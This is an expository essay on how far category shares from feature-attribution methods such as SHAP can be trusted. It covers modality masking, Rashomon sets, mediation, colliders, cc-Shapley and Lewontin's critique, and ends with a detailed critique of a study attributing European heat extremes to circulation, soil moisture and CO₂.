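Masking a whole modality shows whether a model can do without it, which no share of movement can show, but this method has weaknesses too. Cascone and colleagues replaced the sound with silence and tracked the score that the model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B gave to words for the source of a sound, such as "baby". The contribution from audio fell by 0.66 on average, but the contribution from video rose by 0.69, so the score hardly changed. Anyone judging by the score alone would have concluded that the sound didn't matter.

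Silence is also an input. In two other models, it raised the average score of the model's words, although the audio contribution fell. The researchers got a clearer result by combining the picture from one video with the sound from another. When a model mentioned the event that was only in the sound, audio contributed more than video to those words in all six models that produced enough such words to judge.

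Masking results also depend on the task. LXMERT answers 72.5% of questions about photographs correctly, 31% without the photograph and 8% without the question. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the gap between 31% and 8% mostly reflects the task, since a question reveals what type of answer to give. Their ratio gives the same model a text share of 51.5%, an almost even split between text and image.

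"Text dominance" can mean that text features cause most of the change in a model's output, that an average word changes the output more than an average frame does, or that the model stays accurate without the other modalities. VideoLLaMA3 fits the first two descriptions on EgoSchema, where the question and answers account for 70% of the total change and 86% when measured per feature. It fits the third only partly. The model got 35 of the 50 questions right with the video and 22 without it, while guessing would get about 10, so the text alone helped considerably but the model also used the video.

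## Does a dominant category tell us anything about the world?

A headline such as "weather dominates emissions" can be read as any of three claims:

- This model's forecasts depend more on weather than on emissions.
- Any model that forecasts pollution well would depend more on weather.
- Weather causes more of the pollution than emissions do.

A category share is direct evidence only about the model it was calculated from, because the calculation uses only that model and its input data. In the subtropical pollution model of Utsho and colleagues, for example, latitude had a larger score than all four weather features together. Latitude stands in for causes of pollution that differ between places, such as industry, traffic and climate, and it might add little to a model that had data on those.

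### Would another good model rely on the same category?

Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that are about equally accurate. If *M*(*h*) is the accuracy of model *h*, and *h*₀ is the best model, the Rashomon set contains every model within a tolerance ε of the best:

$$R_\varepsilon=\{h : M(h)\ge M(h_0)-\varepsilon\}$$

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) proposed reporting the range of a feature's importance over this set instead of a single number. Their measure, model reliance, is a form of permutation importance that uses the ratio of the error after shuffling to the original error, instead of the difference. A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature. The measure also works for whole categories. In the earlier example of two nearly identical readings, the range for either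 reading would start at 1, since a model can ignore one and use the other with almost no loss of accuracy.

A single model can give a very unrepresentative feature ranking. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Across seven of the datasets, tau ranged from −0.22 to 0.71. When the best 100 trees were used instead of the single best one, tau ranged from 0.59 to 0.93.

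Some of this instability matters less for categories. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that across 50 models trained on the same breast-cancer data, the ranking of two measurements of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, flipped 48% of the time. Three other pairs of highly correlated features flipped 28% to 42% of the time. Perimeter and area both measure size, so a "size" category might be as stable as the combined sieve measurements were in the asphalt study.

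Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, found similar instability with genes. She trained 10,000 models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model's weights small) on each of 100 splits of the data. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but the gene HMGCS2 ranked in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised ones. Differences in ranking were reproducible for individual genes but not for pathways, which are groups of genes that work together. This is mildly encouraging for categories, although the pathway differences may be noise, and their irreproducibility doesn't prove that the models agree.

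Averaging explanations over many models does not necessarily help. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who averaged the attributions of their models and reported the top 50 genes. In 43 cases, the list combined genes from strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any model the researcher had trained, so it did not describe any model whose accuracy had been measured.

The amount of disagreement also depends on the software. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that train many models automatically, on 28 datasets. It looked for the feature that ranked near the top in the largest fraction of near-best models. With a small tolerance, agreement was almost complete among AutoGluon's models for most datasets, but much lower among H2O's.

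Models can agree on one feature and still disagree about all the others, and about which category has the largest total. Woźnica and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that complete agreement on this measure makes it impossible to pick a model for its explanation without losing accuracy. They used a different importance measure for H2O's neural networks, which may explain some of the gap between the packages.

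These comparisons all leave out features that nobody recorded. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with credit records for 10,459 people. Every near-optimal model relied on the external risk estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. But the data lacked likely predictors such as income. If income matters, the correct formula may differ between rich and poor applicants, and the formula for one group may fit the whole dataset relatively badly. Donnelly and colleagues therefore widened the set of models they considered to include less accurate ones.

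The best model was 71% accurate. Once the set included models with 68% accuracy, at least one model in it did not depend on the risk estimate. The researchers conclude that other features could easily replace it. They had no replacement to test, so their result shows only that the data can't rule this out.

### When weather acts through emissions

A study of ozone pollution in China illustrates both disagreement between models and the difficulty of inferring causes from them. In *Deciphering the impacts of meteorology on surface ozone variability in eastern China*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of tree model on daily data from 2013 to 2023. The inputs were 14 weather features, the day of the year, and a running count of days that stood in for slow changes such as emissions policy.

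In two of the three regions, all five models attributed more than half of the rise in ozone before 2019 to the day count. In the third, the Pearl River Delta, three models attributed about 46% to it and two about 28%, and those two also underestimated the rise. Estimates of temperature's effect on ozone in the North China Plain ranged from 1.74 to 2.70 parts per billion per degree. Ye and colleagues think correlated features probably caused these differences, because each type of model divides the effect among them differently.

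Even if the models had agreed, it would be unclear what "weather" includes. Heat speeds up ozone formation, but it also increases emissions of the gases that form ozone. Some of temperature's effect on ozone therefore comes through emissions, which statisticians call mediation. The models had no daily emissions data, so the effect of extra emissions on a hot day probably counts mostly as weather.

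Suppose each degree of heat directly adds 1 unit of ozone and also adds half a tonne of emissions, and each tonne adds 3 units of ozone. Temperature is always 2 degrees above or below average. Traffic independently moves emissions up or down by 1 tonne. The shares of movement depend on how the analyst credits the emissions that heat causes:

| Heat-driven emissions count as | Temperature | Emissions |
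|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Both rows describe the same town correctly. A town preparing for hotter summers needs to know the total effect of heat, which is 2.5 units of ozone per degree. If the town stopped emissions from rising with temperature, each degree would add only 1 unit.

### When something else causes both

Confounding occurs when an outside factor affects both a category and the outcome. Suppose a factory produces smoke and lorry traffic on the same days. If a model includes traffic counts but no data on the factory, traffic's share will include the effect of the factory's smoke. The model may forecast pollution very well, but banning the lorries would improve the air much less than traffic's share suggests.

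Fisher and colleagues worked out conditions under which model reliance does reflect a causal effect. Let *T* be 1 for people who receive a treatment and 0 for others, and let *C* be their other recorded characteristics. The model must give the true average outcome for every combination of *T* and *C*. *C* must account for all confounding, and there must be treated and untreated people at every value of *C*. With squared error, the model's reliance on the treatment is then

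$$1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid T,C)]}\sum_{t\in\{0,1\}}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}(Y_1-Y_0\mid T=t)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\text{CATE}(C)\mid T=t)\Bigr\}$$

*Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are a person's outcomes with and without treatment, and CATE(*C*) is the average effect among people with characteristics *C*.

Even under these conditions, reliance depends on how common the treatment is. If a drug raises everyone's score by 4 points and the unexplained variance is 4, reliance is 3 when half the people take the drug but only 1.38 when 5% do. Reliance can also be high when the average effect is zero, provided the drug helps some people and harms others.

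### Colliders and suppression

A feature can even get credit when it is unrelated to the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

Here *C* is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, with an average of 60 grams and a standard deviation of 25. *Y* is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and *U* is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent.

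A reading of 130 by itself implies an 18% chance of diabetes. If the patient ate only 40 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, the chance is 87%. If the patient ate 80 grams, it is 1%, because the large breakfast explains the high reading.

Glucose is a collider, a variable affected by two separate causes. Once its value is known, each cause gives information about the other. Breakfast is a suppressor, a feature that helps a model by removing noise from another feature.

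For the patient who ate 40 grams, the predicted chance is 72 percentage points above the average of 15%. With conditional removal, breakfast contributes nothing if it is added first and 69 points if it is added after glucose, so its Shapley value is about 34 points, and glucose's is about 37. In a summary by category, diet would have a 48% share. A good model should use breakfast in this way, but the share does not mean that breakfast accounts for nearly half of this patient's diabetes.

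Colliders can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In another of Martin and Haufe's simulations, high body mass index was associated with a higher risk of diabetes, as it is in reality. But its ordinary Shapley values made it appear to lower the risk, because the calculation also included two blood-sugar measurements that acted as colliders.

### The cc-Shapley repair

Scoring each feature alone would avoid collider bias, but it would miss joint effects. Martin and Haufe's example has the same form as the earlier town whose pollution was the product of two independent features, neither of which explained anything alone. (This requires features that average zero, whereas the paper's notation implies values of 0 and 1, for which each feature would be informative alone.)

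Their method, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context"), keeps the Shapley weights but changes what each feature adds. Ordinarily, the analyst calculates what a feature adds when the values of other features have been observed. In cc-Shapley, the analyst calculates what it would add if someone had set those values from outside, which the notation do(*S*) represents:

$$I_{\text{do}(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\text{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \text{do}(S)]$$

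If a doctor set the patient's glucose level with a drip, the level would not be evidence about diabetes and the size of the breakfast would be irrelevant, so breakfast gets zero credit. Glucose still gets its 37 points, because setting the breakfast gives the same result as observing it.

These values are hard to use as category shares because they no longer add up to the prediction minus the baseline. They total 37 points, about half of the 72-point gap. They also don't identify causes. Glucose gets all the credit, although diabetes raises glucose and not the other way round. An older method, do-Shapley, also sets the value of the feature being scored. It would give glucose no credit, because changing a patient's glucose reading doesn't change whether the patient has diabetes.

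To use cc-Shapley, the analyst has to know which features affect which others, and which affect the outcome, and usually has to estimate the size of those effects. The method also assumes there are no hidden confounders. In 3,000 simulated linear systems, Martin and Haufe used an algorithm to recover the causal structure from the data, but this works only in special cases. Otherwise, experts often have to supply the structure.

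Another test of the method used real protein measurements with a published causal structure. One protein, PKC, had a slightly positive association with the target protein. Ordinary Shapley values made its effect look mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley kept it positive. This would be expected if colliders had distorted the ordinary values, but the test depends on the published structure being right.

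### Checking an attribution against physics

In some fields, researchers can check a model with an independent calculation. In *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification*, Mahshook and Banerjee (2026) did this for spin Hall conductivity, which measures how well a material converts an electric current into a sideways flow of electron spin. They trained a random forest to predict it from 211 features of a compound's chemical composition.

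SHAP gave a high rank to the fraction of outer electrons in p orbitals, one type of electron state. The researchers had included this feature because orbital mixing contributes to the effect. But platinum compounds dominated the high values in the training data, and the model had learned to associate the feature with platinum. When the researchers broke this association, the feature's effect on the prediction fell from 3.7 to 0.53 in the model's transformed units.

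A Gaussian process, a very different type of model, showed the same association with platinum. Models can agree because they learned the same pattern from the same data, so their agreement doesn't show that the pattern reflects a physical cause.

Mahshook and Banerjee then calculated the conductivity of several compounds from quantum mechanics. For VPt₈, which contains platinum, the calculation gave 1,393 units, close to the model's prediction of 1,452. For HgOsPb₂, which contains none, it gave 2,703, almost four times the prediction of 717.

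The researchers take this as confirmation that the model underestimates compounds without platinum. The result fits that explanation, but one compound is weak evidence, especially since the model predicted no value above 2,000 for any of about 40,000 compositions. In a separate test, raising the scores of compounds that contained other heavy elements but no platinum put 19 of the 25 best compounds in the top 150, up from 17. The researchers tried four thresholds for what counts as a high value, and the adjustment helped at only one of them.

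The calculations also exposed a probable error in the training data. The recorded value for hafnium carbide was 3.62, the model predicted 695, and the new calculation gave 120. Both the record and the prediction therefore appear to be wrong, which SHAP alone could not have shown.

### Can interacting causes have separate percentages?

Even if we fully understand the causes of something, we may not be able to assign each one a percentage. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one mixes mortar and the other lays bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin argued that the same applies to genes and environment, because they act together to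 produce a person's height.

Suppose a crop's yield is water times fertiliser. With 3 units of water and 2 of fertiliser, the yield is 6. Removing either input reduces the yield to zero, so in that sense each is responsible for all of it. Shapley values would split the 6 equally, but that split comes from the symmetry rule, not from observing the crop.

Scientists often divide the variance instead. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the answer is "local", meaning it holds only for the population studied. Two farms illustrate his objection. On each farm, all four combinations of water and fertiliser are equally common, and the variance shares are Shapley effects.

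| | Water used | Fertiliser used | Water's share | Fertiliser's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm 1 | 1 or 3 | 4 or 6 | 85% | 15% |
| Farm 2 | 4 or 6 | 1 or 3 | 15% | 85% |

Crop yield follows the same formula on both farms, and each input varies by the same amount. Water dominates on Farm 1 because fertiliser is plentiful there, so each extra unit of water increases the yield more.

The shares are also a poor guide to what would happen if someone removed a source of variation. Farm 1's yields have a variance of 30. If the farmer gave every plot 6 units of fertiliser, fertiliser would no longer vary, but the variance of the yields would rise to 36. Lewontin made the same point about genes. Even if a trait has a heritability of 100%, meaning that genetic differences account for all its variation in a population, a simple change in the environment could still alter the trait completely.

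Lewontin allowed an exception for effects that add up. In that case, a unit of water has the same effect whatever the amount of fertiliser, so the data can reveal a general relationship. But the percentages still depend on how much each input varies.

### Percentages for a stated population or comparison

The best reply to Lewontin is that a percentage can be meaningful without being universal. Northcott (2006) acknowledges in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another. Water's 85% correctly describes Farm 1 and is wrong only if someone applies it to Farm 2 or to crops in general.

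Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, goes further and defends comparing causes even for a single plant. He defines the strength of a cause as the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome under a stated alternative, with everything else held constant:

$$E(C_1\ \&\ W)-E(C_0\ \&\ W)$$

*E* is the outcome, *C*₁ is the actual level of the cause, *C*₀ is the alternative, and *W* stands for the background conditions. Genes and environment are then equally responsible for a plant's height if *C*₀ is having no genes or no environment at all. With other alternatives, one can matter more.

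In Northcott's example, three fertilisers and three breeds of plant have effects on height that add up. Fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance in height. Yet switching all plants to the best breed would raise the average height by 5 units, more than the 3 units gained from a modest improvement in the mix of fertilisers. A larger improvement in fertiliser would add 7.5 units, and a partial switch to the best breed would add 2.5. A farmer choosing what to buy needs these comparisons, and relying on the 97% could lead to the wrong choice.

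Such differences are well defined even when causes interact, but their sum may not equal the total. In the crop example, they add up to 12, twice the yield.

The comparison also requires knowing what would happen under the alternative, and a good forecasting model may not provide that information. For a patient with a glucose reading of 130, changing the breakfast entry from 40 to 80 grams lowers the predicted chance of diabetes from 87% to 1%, but giving the patient a larger breakfast would not cure diabetes.

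## How well does one published set of shares hold up?

Hot weather is a good test case because scientists already know a lot about its causes. In *Quantifying atmospheric and land drivers of hot temperature extremes*, Garcia Mesa, Palma and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict extremely hot summer days at six places in Europe and North Africa. They attribute 66% to 86% of the total SHAP value to atmospheric circulation, the large-scale pattern of air pressure, and the rest to soil moisture and carbon dioxide (CO₂). They also ran several variants of the analysis, and the journal published the reviews, so readers can check many of their choices.

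### How the researchers got the percentages

A day counts as extreme if its maximum temperature is above the 90th percentile for that time of year in 1950–2000. The networks estimate the chance of an extreme day from three categories of input:

- Circulation consists of three maps from the day before. They show the pressure at sea level and the heights at which air pressure falls to 500 and 200 hectopascals (hPa). Each map covers the North Atlantic, Europe and northern Africa with about 7,000 grid points, so the category contains about 21,000 numbers.
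- Soil moisture consists of three numbers, one for each depth, averaged over the previous week and over a 100-kilometre square around the site.
- CO₂ is a single number, the average concentration for that summer.

For each site, the researchers trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting points. They trained the networks on the summers of 1950 to 2013 and tested them on 2014 to 2024.

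The attributions came from GradientExplainer, a tool in the SHAP software. It pairs the day being explained, *x*, with a baseline day, *b*, and blends the two in varying proportions. The attribution of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{b,\alpha}\Bigl[(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies the difference between the two days by the network's sensitivity to that input, and averages the result over many blends and baseline days. For the baseline, the researchers used all non-extreme days from 1950 to 2013.

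The gradient formula only approximates the Shapley value. Suppose a network's output is the square of a pressure reading times a dryness reading, and both rise from 0 to 1. Shapley's formula gives each reading half the credit, while the gradient formula gives two thirds to pressure. Garcia Mesa and colleagues chose the tool because a related method had done well in an earlier comparison, but they did not compare methods on their own networks.

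These are the published shares, from south to north. The last column shows the number of false alarms among the 253 days that the networks most confidently labelled extreme.

| Site | Circulation | Soil moisture | CO₂ | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrakech | 83.5% | 0.2% | 16.3% | 79 |
| Córdoba | 73.3% | 9.4% | 17.3% | 37 |
| Belgrade | 68.3% | 16.4% | 15.3% | 76 |
| Lyon | 66.2% | 15.4% | 18.3% | 38 |
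| Hannover | 85.6% | 10.8% | 3.5% | 87 |
| Stockholm | 71.9% | 19.7% | 8.4% | 108 |

### Thousands of grid points against four numbers

Circulation may have the largest share because it has about 21,000 inputs, while the other categories have four in total. Whether this difference matters depends on when the researchers took absolute values, as in the earlier examples of cancellation.

Suppose that on one hot day, the grid points near the site raise the predicted chance by 40 percentage points. Some distant grid points raise it by 30, others lower it by 30, and dry soil raises it by 10. If the analyst sums the map before taking absolute values, circulation has 40 of 50 points, or 80%. If the analyst takes absolute values at each grid point, circulation has 100 of 110 points, or 91%. This could easily happen in practice, because the attribution maps for two of the three circulation fields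 were noisy in the Hannover heatwave that the researchers examined.

Garcia Mesa and colleagues write that they averaged each feature's absolute SHAP values over time and divided by the total for all features. The caption of their main chart also refers to mean absolute values. In their description, "feature" could mean either a grid point or a whole map.

But some of the published shares are negative, so they can't be averages of absolute values. In an appendix chart for a version that counts the hottest 20% of days as extreme, the CO₂ share is −0.2% for Hannover and the soil share is −0.3% for Marrakech. In another, for a version with only the 500 hPa map, the soil share for Marrakech is −1.9%. The Hannover shares are 89.1%, 11.1% and −0.2%, which add up to 100% only if the last is counted as negative.

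The main chart has a similar problem. It gives Marrakech's soil share as 0.2% with a standard error of 0.9 points, calculated from the 20 networks. The standard error of a set of non-negative numbers can't exceed their average, even when all but one are zero. So either this error bar is wrong or some networks had negative soil shares. The error bar could be wrong, since the researchers had already corrected one error-bar mistake during review.

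The most likely explanation is that Garcia Mesa and colleagues averaged signed values in all of these charts and described the calculation incorrectly. They have archived their code and data, so anyone can settle the question by rerunning the calculation.

Signed values are rarely useful for shares, but they would suit this study well. The networks labelled the selected days extreme and the baseline consists of ordinary days, so there is a clear gap in output to divide. If the average output were 60 percentage points higher on the selected days, Córdoba's shares would mean that circulation accounted for about 44 points, CO₂ for 10 and soil moisture for 6. Opposite effects in different parts of the map would cancel, and the number of grid points would matter much less.

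Signed values would also change the meaning of the smallest share. Garcia Mesa and colleagues call soil moisture's influence at Marrakech negligible, and explain that the soil there is dry all summer and varies little. But if the 0.2% share was computed from signed values, soil moisture could also have raised the prediction on some days and lowered it about as much on others.

The version with only the 500 hPa map gives some evidence of how much the number of inputs affects circulation's share. It removes two thirds of the circulation inputs, yet circulation's share falls by only 3 to 8 percentage points, and the networks remain about as accurate. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the 500 hPa map already had most of circulation's credit at nearly every site and still has about 7,000 grid points.

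### Which days do the shares describe?

The researchers explained only the 50% most confident extreme predictions. At every site, this gave 253 days, a quarter of the 1,011 test days. The identical totals suggest that the researchers selected a fixed number of days instead of half of each site's extreme predictions.

Of the 253 days selected for each city, 15% at Córdoba and 43% at Stockholm were not extreme. Stockholm had only 177 extreme days in the whole test period, so at least 76 of its selected days had to be false alarms. Córdoba had 350 extreme days, and the selection missed all but 216 of them.

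The percentages therefore describe what made the networks confident that a day would be extreme, which is not quite the same as what made extreme days hot. Averaging over only the correct predictions would bring the two closer. The confidence threshold probably matters little. Garcia Mesa and colleagues report that the results are not sensitive to it, and during review they showed that the main shares were similar when they included all extreme predictions.

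### CO₂ compared with the past

CO₂ has one value for each summer, so it can't explain why 14 August 2021, the peak of a record heatwave at Córdoba, was hotter than a mild day two weeks earlier. Its share comes from differences between recent summers and earlier ones.

That difference is large because the middle of the baseline period is about 37 years before the middle of the test period. If CO₂ had risen by the same amount every year, a typical test summer would be about 14 times as far from the baseline average as from the test-period average. With ordinary days from 2014 to 2024 as the baseline, CO₂ would probably have a much smaller share, for the same reason that the share for emissions shrank earlier when the baseline moved closer to the present. The networks also had to extrapolate, because CO₂ concentrations in the test years are higher than any in the training data.

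The baseline did change during the review, but in a different way. The researchers first used days of all kinds. A referee suggested using only non-extreme days, since the question was why a network predicted an extreme. The researchers tried both, found little difference and adopted the suggestion. A large difference would have been surprising, because 86% to 89% of the days in the original period were non-extreme.

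Another anonymous referee, in *Review of "Quantifying atmospheric and land drivers of hot temperature extremes"*, found it puzzling that the CO₂ share ranged from 5.6% at Hannover to 21.8% at Córdoba in the paper's first version. The referee expected human-caused warming to have a fairly similar effect across the region, and suspected that CO₂ was standing in for each site's own trend in hot days.

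The researchers replied that the signal of climate change appears unevenly in local weather. That is true, but it doesn't show that the networks had learned an effect of CO₂. *Review II of "Quantifying atmospheric and land drivers of hot temperature extremes"* proposed testing this by replacing CO₂ with the year and retraining the networks. If the shares stayed the same, CO₂ would be acting as a "generic trend regressor", meaning that any steadily rising number could replace it.

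When the researchers ran the test, the shares were similar at four sites, but at Córdoba and Marrakech CO₂ got more credit than the year did. Those two exceptions are weak evidence for a specific effect of CO₂. Its concentration has risen faster in recent decades, so the test summers lie further outside the training data in CO₂ concentration than in calendar year.

The researchers accepted the point and proposed describing CO₂ as a stand-in for the long-term trend, which combines human-caused warming, other local changes and natural variability. They also offered to remove the claims about human influence. But the published paper still includes "a contribution of the anthropogenic factor through CO2 concentrations" in its abstract and a "clear anthropogenic contribution" in its discussion of the Córdoba heatwave. Human activity has certainly made hot extremes more common, but the CO₂ share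 can't measure the size of that effect.

### Soil moisture and circulation overlap

Garcia Mesa and colleagues say that moisture in neighbouring soil layers is strongly correlated, which makes it hard to assign credit to the middle layer. Adding the credit for the three layers together largely solves that problem, provided the values keep their signs until after the addition. The overlap between soil moisture and circulation is harder to deal with.

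Weeks of high pressure bring little rain and dry out the soil. The networks receive only the previous day's circulation, so the effect of earlier high pressure may count as soil moisture. Conversely, some of the soil's effect may count as circulation, because dry soil heats the air above it, and the warm air expands and raises the 500 hPa level. Global warming also raises that level, so some of its effect may count as circulation too. As with ozone and heat-driven emissions, the share depends on which category the analyst credits with an effect that passes through another.

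An experiment from the review shows that the choice of circulation map can greatly change the soil share. The researchers trained networks with CO₂, the top soil layer and a single circulation map. Accuracy was similar whether the map showed the 500 hPa height or sea-level pressure, but Stockholm's soil share was about twice as large with sea-level pressure. The researchers think the networks relied more on the soil because sea-level pressure is a noisier signal. The 500 hPa height may also include some of the warming that dry soil causes. Either way, a reader can't interpret the soil share without knowing which circulation data the network had.

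The researchers also changed the moisture data in the published variants. The same referee had pointed out that the study's soil moisture came from a computer simulation of the land surface, and had asked for more emphasis on observations. Long-term soil measurements are scarce, so the researchers used two drought indices calculated from weather observations over 30 days. The Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI) uses only rainfall, while the Standardized Precipitation Evapotranspiration Index (SPEI) also subtracts an estimate of the water lost to the air. In both versions, the researchers used observed temperatures to identify the extreme days and left out Marrakech because of missing data.

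| Version | Circulation, all sites | Soil, Córdoba | Soil, Lyon | Soil, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 66–86% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 19.7% |
| Hottest 20% of days | 68–89% | 9.5% | 14.2% | 12.1% |
| Only the 500 hPa map | 63–82% | 10.6% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| SPEI | 62–88% | 7.2% | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| SPI | 62–87% | 1.0% | 17.5% | 12.6% |

(For the second row, the paper's text gives circulation a range of 63.9% to 83.7%, which does not match the chart.)

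Circulation's share is above 60% at every site in every version, but the soil shares are much less stable. At Córdoba, soil moisture's share falls from 9.4% to 1.0% with the rainfall index. Part of that drop could come from the new temperature data, but the versions with the two drought indices used the same temperatures and gave 7.2% and 1.0%.

Garcia Mesa and colleagues take this as a sign that SPEI describes soil moisture better. That is plausible, but SPEI's estimate of water loss depends on temperature, so the index also reflects how hot the preceding weeks were. Hot days tend to come in runs, so a network could use that information even if the soil had no effect.

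The researchers also say that soil moisture's influence increases northward, but the variants support this only loosely. Hannover is much further north than Lyon but has a smaller soil share in every variant, and Lyon has a larger share than Stockholm with both drought indices. The southern sites do consistently have smaller soil shares than the other four.

### Soil moisture as an amplifier

The paper cites earlier research in which circulation triggers a heatwave and dry soil intensifies it. A percentage for each category doesn't show this interaction. Suppose high pressure alone raises the chance of an extreme day by 40 percentage points, dry soil alone has no effect, and the two together raise it by 60. The Shapley values are 50 for circulation and 10 for soil, so soil's share is only 17%, even though dry soil makes the increase from high pressure half as large again.

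So soil could have a small share overall and still have a large effect on the hottest days, which matter most. Garcia Mesa and colleagues suggest that soil moisture might matter more for rarer, hotter extremes. They tried to test this on the hottest 5% of days, but the networks had too few examples to make reliable predictions, so they rightly left out those shares.

### How much did the shares move between drafts?

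The study's three versions show how much ordinary changes in procedure can affect the results. Garcia Mesa and colleagues released the first version in November 2025, and the tracked changes in the final draft show the previous version's figures.

| Version | Circulation | Soil, Marrakech | Soil, Córdoba | Soil, Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 67–90% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 15% |
| May 2026 | 67–82% | 1.4% | 12.0% | 21.4% |
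| September 2026 | 66–86% | 0.2% | 9.4% | 15.4% |

For the second version, the researchers switched the baseline to a random sample of 300 non-extreme days. They also began assigning whole years, rather than random individual days, to training or validation (the data used to decide when to stop training), because neighbouring days are so similar that splitting them up had made validation too easy. For the final version, they used the same validation years for all 20 networks and included every non-extreme day in the baseline.

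These changes are improvements, and circulation ranked first throughout. But Lyon's soil share rose by about 6 percentage points and then fell by 6, while its published standard error is only 1.4. That error measures variation from the networks' random starting points, not from changes to the data split or baseline.

The standard errors for circulation are also hard to interpret. If the shares in each network add up to 100%, circulation's share can vary no more than the other two combined. Lyon's standard errors are 1.4 points for soil moisture and 1.8 for CO₂, so circulation's should be at most 3.2, but the chart gives 6.9. The error bars must therefore measure something other than the spread of the shares, perhaps differences in the overall size of the attributions. A list of the 20 circulation shares would show how often a single network gave a different result.

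### What is settled and what needs a new run

The study makes a strong case that these networks relied mainly on circulation to predict extreme days. Circulation has more than half of the total everywhere, so it would still rank first if soil moisture and CO₂ were combined. The review also produced evidence that does not depend on SHAP. When the researchers trained a network on only soil moisture and CO₂, its accuracy did not exceed 70% for either extreme or ordinary days, while the full networks averaged 82% to 86% across the two.

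The smaller shares are much less certain, and some fairly cheap calculations would help:

- Rerunning the archived code with absolute values at each grid point, for each map and not at all would show how much the order matters.
- Replacing whole categories with values from baseline days would give exact grouped Shapley values. The networks would not need retraining.
- A baseline of ordinary days from 2014 to 2024 would show how much of the CO₂ share comes from the comparison with earlier decades.
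- Training networks without soil moisture, and others without CO₂, would show whether either category improves the predictions.

The researchers recommend testing other types of model and warn that readers cannot assume the explanations represent reality. More runs of the same kind would not change that. To find out how much dry soil adds to a heatwave, scientists can run a physical climate model twice, with the same circulation but different soil moisture. That would give an answer in degrees for a stated change in soil moisture, which is more useful than a percentage.

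### A short specification for category shares

Most of the uncertainty about this study comes from details that would fit into a paragraph or a small table. Anyone who publishes category shares should report these nine:

| Item | What to report | The hot-extremes study |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Movement, accuracy or variance, and whether signs remain | Movement of the networks' output; text and charts conflict on signs |
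| Cases | Which cases, how many, and how many the model got wrong | 253 days per site, of which 37 to 108 were false alarms |
| Baseline | Its source and period, and the gap between its average output and that of the cases | Non-extreme days from 1950 to 2013 |
| Removal rule | How absent features get their values | Gradual blending with baseline days |
| Category list | Every feature in each category | Three maps, three soil layers, one CO₂ value |
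| Order of adding | Whether absolute values come before or after adding over features, cases and models | Unclear for the grid points |
| Interactions | The size of joint effects, or the rule that divides them | Divided by the gradient formula, with no separate figure |
| Spread over models | The range of shares across retrained models | Standard errors from 20 networks, apparently not for the shares themselves |
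| Alternative grouping | The shares under one other reasonable set of categories | None, though the version with only the 500 hPa map tests a narrower circulation category |
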